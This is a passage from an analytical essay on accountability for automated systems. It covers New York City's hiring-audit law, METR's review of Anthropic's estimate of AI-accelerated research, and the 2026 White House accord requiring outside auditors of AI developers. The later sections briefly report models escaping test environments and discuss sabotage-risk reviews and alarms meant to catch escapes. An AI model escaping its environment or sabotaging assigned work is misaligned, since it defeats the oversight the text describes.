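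Federal agencies in the United States have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not include it or any other threshold. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the software without breaking this law. DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". One of the model audits in DCWP's rule, for software that scores applicants for "culture fit", has a table showing a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, with no comment after it.

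Ordinary discrimination law still applies. The guidance tells employers to consult federal, state and city law when deciding how to respond to a bad result, and DCWP passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A woman rejected by the software could complain to the Commission, and the published ratio might help her case, but Local Law 144 itself gives her no right to sue. The employer is therefore accountable to DCWP for having an audit, but has to justify the result only if someone brings a discrimination claim.

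### Looking for the reports

Wright and colleagues studied what an applicant could find out, using a random sample of 391 employers from a list mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked everything the students had found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the team had missed anything.

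They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, they found just 14 reports and 12 notices.

The study cannot show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no published report were breaking the law. An employer with no report may not use hiring software at all. It may use some but have decided that the law does not apply, because a recruiter's opinion counts for more than the score. It may have emailed its notices to applicants, which the law allows and which the students could not see because they did not apply for any jobs. Or it may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private, which would be a breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an observer who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. Of the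 26 employers who replied to the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and there is no formal procedure for challenging that judgment.

Some employers appear to have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken its report down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers may withhold results because a published ratio of 0.5 is useful evidence for anyone suing them, and a lawyer might well advise that a fine from DCWP is the smaller risk.

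### What the published audits measured

The software looks worse in a larger collection of audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours gathering all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of these had at least one ratio below 0.8. The gap between this figure and nine in 386 is smaller than it seems, because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted whole audits. One of DCWP's model audits contains 23 ratios, so an audit can easily include at least one low ratio.

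The numbers themselves are often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* of the *n* known applicants in a group were selected, and *x* other applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

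Suppose 45 of 100 women and 50% of men advance, giving a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the women's rate could be as low as 30% (45/150) if none of them advanced, or as high as 63% (95/150) if all did. With the men's rate held fixed, the ratio could be anything from 0.6 to about 1.27. By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed how many people were of unknown race or sex could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that assuming all these people belong to one group is extreme. When they assumed instead that these people resembled the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

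Using the median can also hide a disparity. If 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for women at the cutoff that decides who gets an interview is 0.25. The audit does not have to include that figure.

Auditors can also pool data from several employers who use the same software, which makes it hard to see how any one employer treats applicants. If there is too little real data, they can use test data, and in some audits the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The vendor often holds what the auditor needs, but the law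 places no duty on the vendor.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring software. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits for employers and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

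DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditor's independence or the quality of the data. DCWP had not used its enforcement workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both. Researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published something, so the review provides little evidence about the harder problem of employers that published nothing.

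Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. DCWP said that it had not done more because it lacked resources, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadlines and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

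The Comptroller is a forum in Bovens's sense and can question and embarrass DCWP, but cannot make it adopt a recommendation. Since then, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has become DCWP's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients, reports that he has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes Levine's strategy, set out around the start of October, of enforcing existing laws more vigorously. These changes partly address the complaint about resources, but they would not change what an employer has to do about a bad audit result.

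### Would a pass mark have helped?

Someone who holds the strict definition can argue that the law failed because it gave nobody power over the outcome. Even with perfect enforcement, the employer with a ratio of 0.5 would have published it, notified applicants and gone on rejecting women at the same rate. The law's supporters expected applicants to put pressure on employers by avoiding those with biased software, but people who need a job may apply anyway. Trained students also often could not find the documents after clicking through 17 or more pages, and none of the reports they found explained enough to help anyone decide whether to apply.

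Gerchick and colleagues blame the design of the audits, the lack of enforcement and the absence of any duty to act on the results. They want employers to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using the software, and the agency to keep every audit in a public archive. Auditors would get more access and report how much the missing data could change their results. Employers would publish contact names and say who had reviewed the findings, to make it easier to hold somebody to account. If the agency could reject incomplete audits, registration would let it block software that had not been properly tested, but it still could not block software because of poor audit results.

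The evidence favours their explanation for why so few reports appeared. A pass mark would not have produced more of them, because an employer who can decide that the law does not cover its software could avoid a pass mark in the same way, and would have a stronger reason to try. The city also could not have safely enforced a pass mark with the data that auditors were using. In one of DCWP's model audits, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. One more woman advancing would have raised it to 0.90.

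Employers' behavior also suggests that publication matters to them. If a bad ratio had no consequences, they would have had little reason to pay for audits and then hide them. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York because of the law, though it still uses it elsewhere. In that case a rule with no pass mark changed what a company does, as one would expect under the broad definition, although nobody outside the company knows whether the software was biased.

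The strict side is still right that someone has to be able to act on a bad result once it is published. In New York, the courts and the agencies that enforce discrimination law have that power. Wright and colleagues observe that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would not normally see this kind of evidence unless it was already pursuing a complaint, while DCWP, which can demand the audits, has no authority over discrimination. The city could narrow that gap without setting a pass mark by requiring employers to file every audit with its Commission on Human Rights.

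## Anthropic and METR: outside evaluation where the company decides

New York City requires employers to hire an auditor but lets them decide what to do about the result. Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, wrote its own safety policy and invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, to examine its records. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The order of events alone doesn't show that METR prompted the disclosure.

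### A policy the company can rewrite

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public statement of what it would do as its models became more capable. The policy described capabilities that would make a model more dangerous and listed the safeguards that each level of capability would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the central promise was that Anthropic would pause its own development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. For example, if tests had shown that the next model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse before going further.

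On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which contains no commitment to pause alone. The company now promises to publish roadmaps for its safety work and, every three to six months, a risk report explaining why it considers its models safe enough. According to *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition. The reasoning is that if one developer stops while its rivals carry on, the world gets the dangerous models anyway. Anthropic has drafted a bill for Congress and still recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but it will not promise to follow those recommendations alone.

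In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has gone back on its word. He says the abandoned commitments include a promise not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and he treats the change as a matter of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments.

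In its defence, Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But it already had competitors in 2023. Anyone who relied on the promise to pause needed it to hold when pausing would be expensive, which is when Anthropic withdrew it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year. None was binding, because the company could release itself from any of them.

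When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company has an internal forum that could hold its executives to account. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which is based on an earlier filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The chief executive therefore has to justify decisions to a board, as in the earlier example of the head of research, but people outside the company cannot make the board ask about a particular release.

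### METR's earlier reviews

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, but the company selects the reviewers. METR neither works for Anthropic nor takes its orders, but Anthropic could choose a different reviewer next time, so METR does not fully meet the definition of an external judge. METR also depends on developers more generally. Its website lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and free use of their models.

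METR criticised Anthropic despite this dependence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence.

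METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published one review of the original and another that covered the expected changes. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two versions of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it: the 11 February version and a revision METR received on 3 March. These paired reviews are better evidence of METR's influence than anything in November, because readers can compare what Anthropic wrote before and after the criticism. But METR influenced the company's argument when the model was already on sale.

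### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's largest project at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

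METR's evaluators saw scores for models that the public had never used. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why the dates when each model became available to most Anthropic employees were particularly useful. With those dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Anyone who looks only at product launches will miss a model that is already helping Anthropic's researchers build its successor.

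METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, and it got more access than it expected. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor got a chance to try the unreleased models itself. It relied on company records and what employees told it. Outsiders normally get far less access than this, but evaluators in this position would struggle to notice if a company had left something out.

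### How Anthropic defines a doubling

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic could meet the threshold that METR was investigating. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to produce still more acceleration. The policy applies whether Anthropic has observed such a doubling or only expects one.

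Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling how much each researcher gets done. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may still fail. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence.

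In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors. METR also read the private version, which, Brinsa reports, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

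In the example above, that is a rise of 19.7 points instead of 20. "Less than two" is true of both 1.97 and 1.1, and METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not. METR therefore criticized the public report for understating the acceleration, but did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a crossing that everyone inside the company knew about.

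### The estimate of 5 November

METR then published its own broader assessment. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025.

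| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how to treat task difficulty. Most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well. The 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

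METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Suppose again that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 10 points, the index would have risen by 12 without it. The new pace is double the old one, but only about 1.7 times the 12 points that Anthropic could have expected without AI's help. The policy mentions both comparisons, so careful readers of METR's estimate could disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, compared the new pace with the fastest earlier one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating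 AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, though METR could disclose that this had happened and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

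This left some published conclusions without the analysis behind them. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Other researchers can dispute METR's benchmark calculations, but they have to take its word for much of the rest. METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

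Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive. The speed concern is serious, since someone who worries about the pace of AI research has good reason not to publish information that could increase it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and nobody outside the company could examine a redacted passage and order Anthropic to restore it.

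Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions it noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The subject of the November assessment may explain the difference. The records that best show how quickly a developer is improving its models, and why, are also the ones a competitor would most like to read. If so, the problem will get worse as AI does more of the research.

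### Did METR cause the disclosure of 10 November?

Anthropic began changing its wording before METR published its two reports on 5 November. In its first filing for the stock-market listing, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, and deleted a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

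The company said it based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since a company can expect a doubling that no existing model has yet shown. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The material METR could not publish also included forecasts for future models, so outsiders have very little evidence to check the company's stated reasons.

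METR and Anthropic were studying the same internal data, which could have led both to the same view without either persuading the other. Anthropic had also been reporting acceleration for months. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic's lawyers had their own reason to update the filing, because American securities law lets investors sue if a registration statement is materially misleading.

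Anthropic could still have been responding to METR, even when it changed its wording on 2 November. METR's staff had been questioning Anthropic's researchers since August, and the company must have read METR's text before 5 November to redact it. Finding out would require the company's drafts and messages from those weeks, or a frank account from the people who made the determination.

### What meeting the threshold required

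The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards. The policy in force in November 2026 contained no such commitment. According to Zinner, Anthropic planned instead to record all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It would also carry out ambitious security research and systematically assess whether its models behave as intended, and it aimed to make its own testers better at defeating its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. Future risk reports would describe its progress, and outsiders would review them.

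These plans would be expensive, and some would make later evaluations more informative. A complete record of development work, for example, would give the next evaluators more to examine. But the plans are the company's own, some are worded as aims, and no outsider can enforce them. In the 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

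### Does METR's influence count as governance?

METR's work gave the public an outside estimate of the acceleration in addition to the company's, and because of it, readers of the August report know that "less than two" meant almost two. AP (2026) reported the estimate the day it appeared. Investors could compare it with the company's filings while those filings were still changing, and legislators could use it without technical staff of their own. METR probably also changed some of Anthropic's statements, as the revised reports of March and May suggest.

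Someone who uses the broad definition can call this governance because outside scrutiny gives a developer a reason to be careful about what it claims. Anthropic knows that METR will publish any disagreement and disclose the redactions. Voluntary arrangements can also prepare the way for binding ones. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Although Mowshowitz criticised the February revision, he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the risk reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

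Under the strict definition, METR informed the people who govern, or who ought to, but did not itself govern. Anthropic decided whether to give METR access, which requests to refuse, what the public could read and which models to release. METR could not have delayed a release, whereas the United States government issued an order affecting Anthropic's models in the same year. METR also could not require McCandlish to justify a redaction, though it could embarrass him by disclosing the redaction. Bovens would count embarrassment as a consequence, so there was some accountability, but it depended on an invitation that Anthropic did not have to repeat.

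The case is also difficult for Dafoe's version of the broad definition, which requires an arrangement to shape how companies build or deploy AI. The evidence shows changes in Anthropic's reports, but not that the company trained, used or released any model differently because of METR. A defender of the broad definition could answer that better reports lead to better decisions later, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

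To give the same investigation more force, Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report and for whatever else its leaders know about the acceleration. Legislators could then read the redacted evidence without passing it on to competitors, which would answer much of McCandlish's objection. A subpoena would be binding, and the people who issued it would answer to voters, but it would compel only disclosure. Congress would still have to pass a law before anyone could use the evidence to stop a model.

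On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this reason in an essay that day, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause shows that a developer may hold back products even when its own policies do not require it to. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, and pausing general release does not by itself stop employees from using new models to build the next ones, which is the activity the threshold was meant to catch.

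## The White House accord of 2026: auditors hired by agreement

METR examined Anthropic's records at the company's invitation, and no other developer had to invite a similar examination. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company agreed to hire an outside auditor. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

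### Four layers

The accord is two pages long, one of them for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks on frontier models. The first is internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. It should also make sure that its models do not break into other people's computer systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments.

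In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone below it and must ensure that the company fixes what they find.

If a model escapes its test environment, a control should detect this and cut the connection. The internal team would stage escapes to see whether the alarm goes off, and the auditor would repeat some of the trials and compare its results with the team's records. If the alarm failed in one trial out of five, the committee would read about it and ask the chief executive when the company would repair it. The company could still release the model before the repair, unless its own rules let the committee prevent that.

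### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). He also told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as safety advocates point out in The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

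Trump announced a task force to follow the matter up, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October and began a 120-day term, which runs to mid-February 2027. It commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

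The accord gives these officials no power to impose penalties, although some have powers under other laws. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when a company broke its own published privacy promises. If a signatory advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models when it had never hired one, the FTC could bring a similar case. A case against a company that had hired a weak auditor would be much harder, because the accord does not define what a good auditor would do.

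### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published one. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the five commitments.

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
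| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines and when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Whether the committee meets at all |

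The last commitment is the weakest because each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Under the deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to use, and before the directors who are supposed to receive the auditor's reports have met. Unless the company already has a suitable committee, its managers will probably choose the auditor and negotiate the terms. A company could meet every deadline due by New Year's Day by forming a team, signing a contract and publishing a plan, without anyone having tested any of its controls.

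### The commitments of 2023

Five of the six signatories had made similar promises three years earlier. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration, and eight more, including Nvidia, followed in September. The companies promised internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and public reports on what their systems could and could not do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. The White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

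In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Congress did not make it law, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary framework under which developers may submit models for review before release. PPC Land describes it as a return to an idea he had abolished 17 months earlier.

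*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of the 11 may have had good security that they did not disclose. That uncertainty is a weakness of the commitments, which did not require the companies to show that they had kept them.

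An external auditor could supply the missing evidence, so the third layer is a real addition to the 2023 commitments. How much it adds depends on the auditor's terms of engagement.

### What the auditor would need

Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are working, which is a narrower question than whether they are good enough. An alarm designed to catch half of all attempted escapes is working if it catches half. The minimum standards due in January could require more, but each company will have its own. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, so any common criteria may come from the companies being audited.

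*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes more demanding audits. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits but does not carry them out. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. They would examine the whole company as well as individual models, because a model with excellent safeguards is still dangerous if an employee can steal a copy.

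The auditor also needs access. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. A developer might claim, for example, that no model can leave its test environment without setting off an alarm. At AAL-1, auditors have limited time to examine a particular system. They might test the alarm and read the logs the company gives them, largely trusting that the logs are complete. At AAL-2, they see more of the organisation and rely less on what it tells them, so they might interview engineers and find out who can switch the alarm off.

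The two upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are meant to be reliable even if the company tries to mislead the auditors. AAL-3 would need longer and more independent checking. At AAL-4, auditors would verify claims continuously, perhaps using records that the company could not alter. An AAL-1 audit should catch an honest mistake in the alarm's settings, but it could easily miss that the company had deleted embarrassing logs.

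Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The accord sets no level, so a signatory that hired a firm to read its policy documents for two weeks could correctly say it had an external auditor.

Independence is harder to write into a contract. New York City's law at least bars auditors who have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor. The accord uses the word "independent", but each company will choose, pay and instruct its own auditor and can hire another one the following year. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat tested having somebody else choose and pay the auditor. A company that still chooses and pays its own could give the auditor a fixed term of several years and let only the board committee end the contract, so that managers could not dismiss an auditor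 over a bad report.

The last requirement is publication. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the deadlines requires anyone to publish the findings. Customers and legislators may therefore learn that an audit took place without learning its results. Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since describing a broken safeguard can help an attacker. But an auditor could still publish its overall conclusion, the level of access it had, and whether the company refused any requests or removed findings. METR disclosed Anthropic's redactions in much this way.

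### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI already had a board committee that goes further than the fourth layer requires. After a 90-day review of the company's safety practices, its Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight body in September 2024, and chief executive Sam Altman left it. The Decoder reported that Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Senior managers brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

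In October 2025 this power gained some outside protection. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and US state attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and give investors ordinary shares. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

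Under those conditions, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the directors of the business. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. When directors of the business decide a question of safety or security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the business, though he may attend the business board's meetings and see the safety information it receives. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

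Kolter is therefore separate from the managers whose work he reviews, but he is not external to OpenAI, because the nonprofit controls the business. The separation is weaker for his three colleagues, who all also sat on the company's board in November 2025. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, which he described as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The written conditions include a power to halt, which is stronger than a power to request, though he may just have been speaking informally.

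He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Although the committee can question OpenAI's managers, the public has no way to question its decisions. The attorneys general are better placed to do so because they can hold OpenAI to its conditions.

### Who held back the models in 2026?

OpenAI held back models at least twice in 2026. In August it said it had paused some development for two weeks because an unreleased model called Astra presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had committed to pausing at that threshold in its Preparedness Framework, a policy similar to Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. OpenAI told the government of the delay voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI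 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns among the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont does not mention the committee.

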